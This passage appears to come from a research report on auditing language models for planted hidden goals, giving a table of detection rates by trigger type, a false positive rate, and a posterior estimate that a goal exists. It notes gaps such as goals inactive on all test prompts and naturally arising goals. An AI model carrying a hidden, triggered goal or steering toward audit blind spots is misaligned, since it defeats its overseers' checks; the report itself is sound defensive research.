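| Rule for raising an alarm | Fixed before the audit, using none of the test models |
| False positives | 1 of 60 models without a planted goal, so at most 8% at 95% confidence |
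| Detection by target type | The table above |
| Declared mix | 40% common trigger, 25% rare trigger, 15% learned from another model, 20% unlisted kinds |
| Detection rate for unlisted kinds | Unknown, counted as 0% |
| Probability of detection | 50%, or 41% using the supported rates |
| The same for a harder mix (15%, 20%, 45%, 20%) | 27%, or 19% using the supported rates |
| Estimate that a goal exists | 10% before the search, 5% to 8% after it |
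| Known gaps | Goals inactive on all 5,000 prompts, and goals that arose naturally |

The last row matters because success on planted goals may not carry over to natural ones, as Karvonen and colleagues warn. If the rates for natural goals were half as high, the probability of detection under the declared mix would be 25%, and the estimate after the search would be about 8% instead of 5%.
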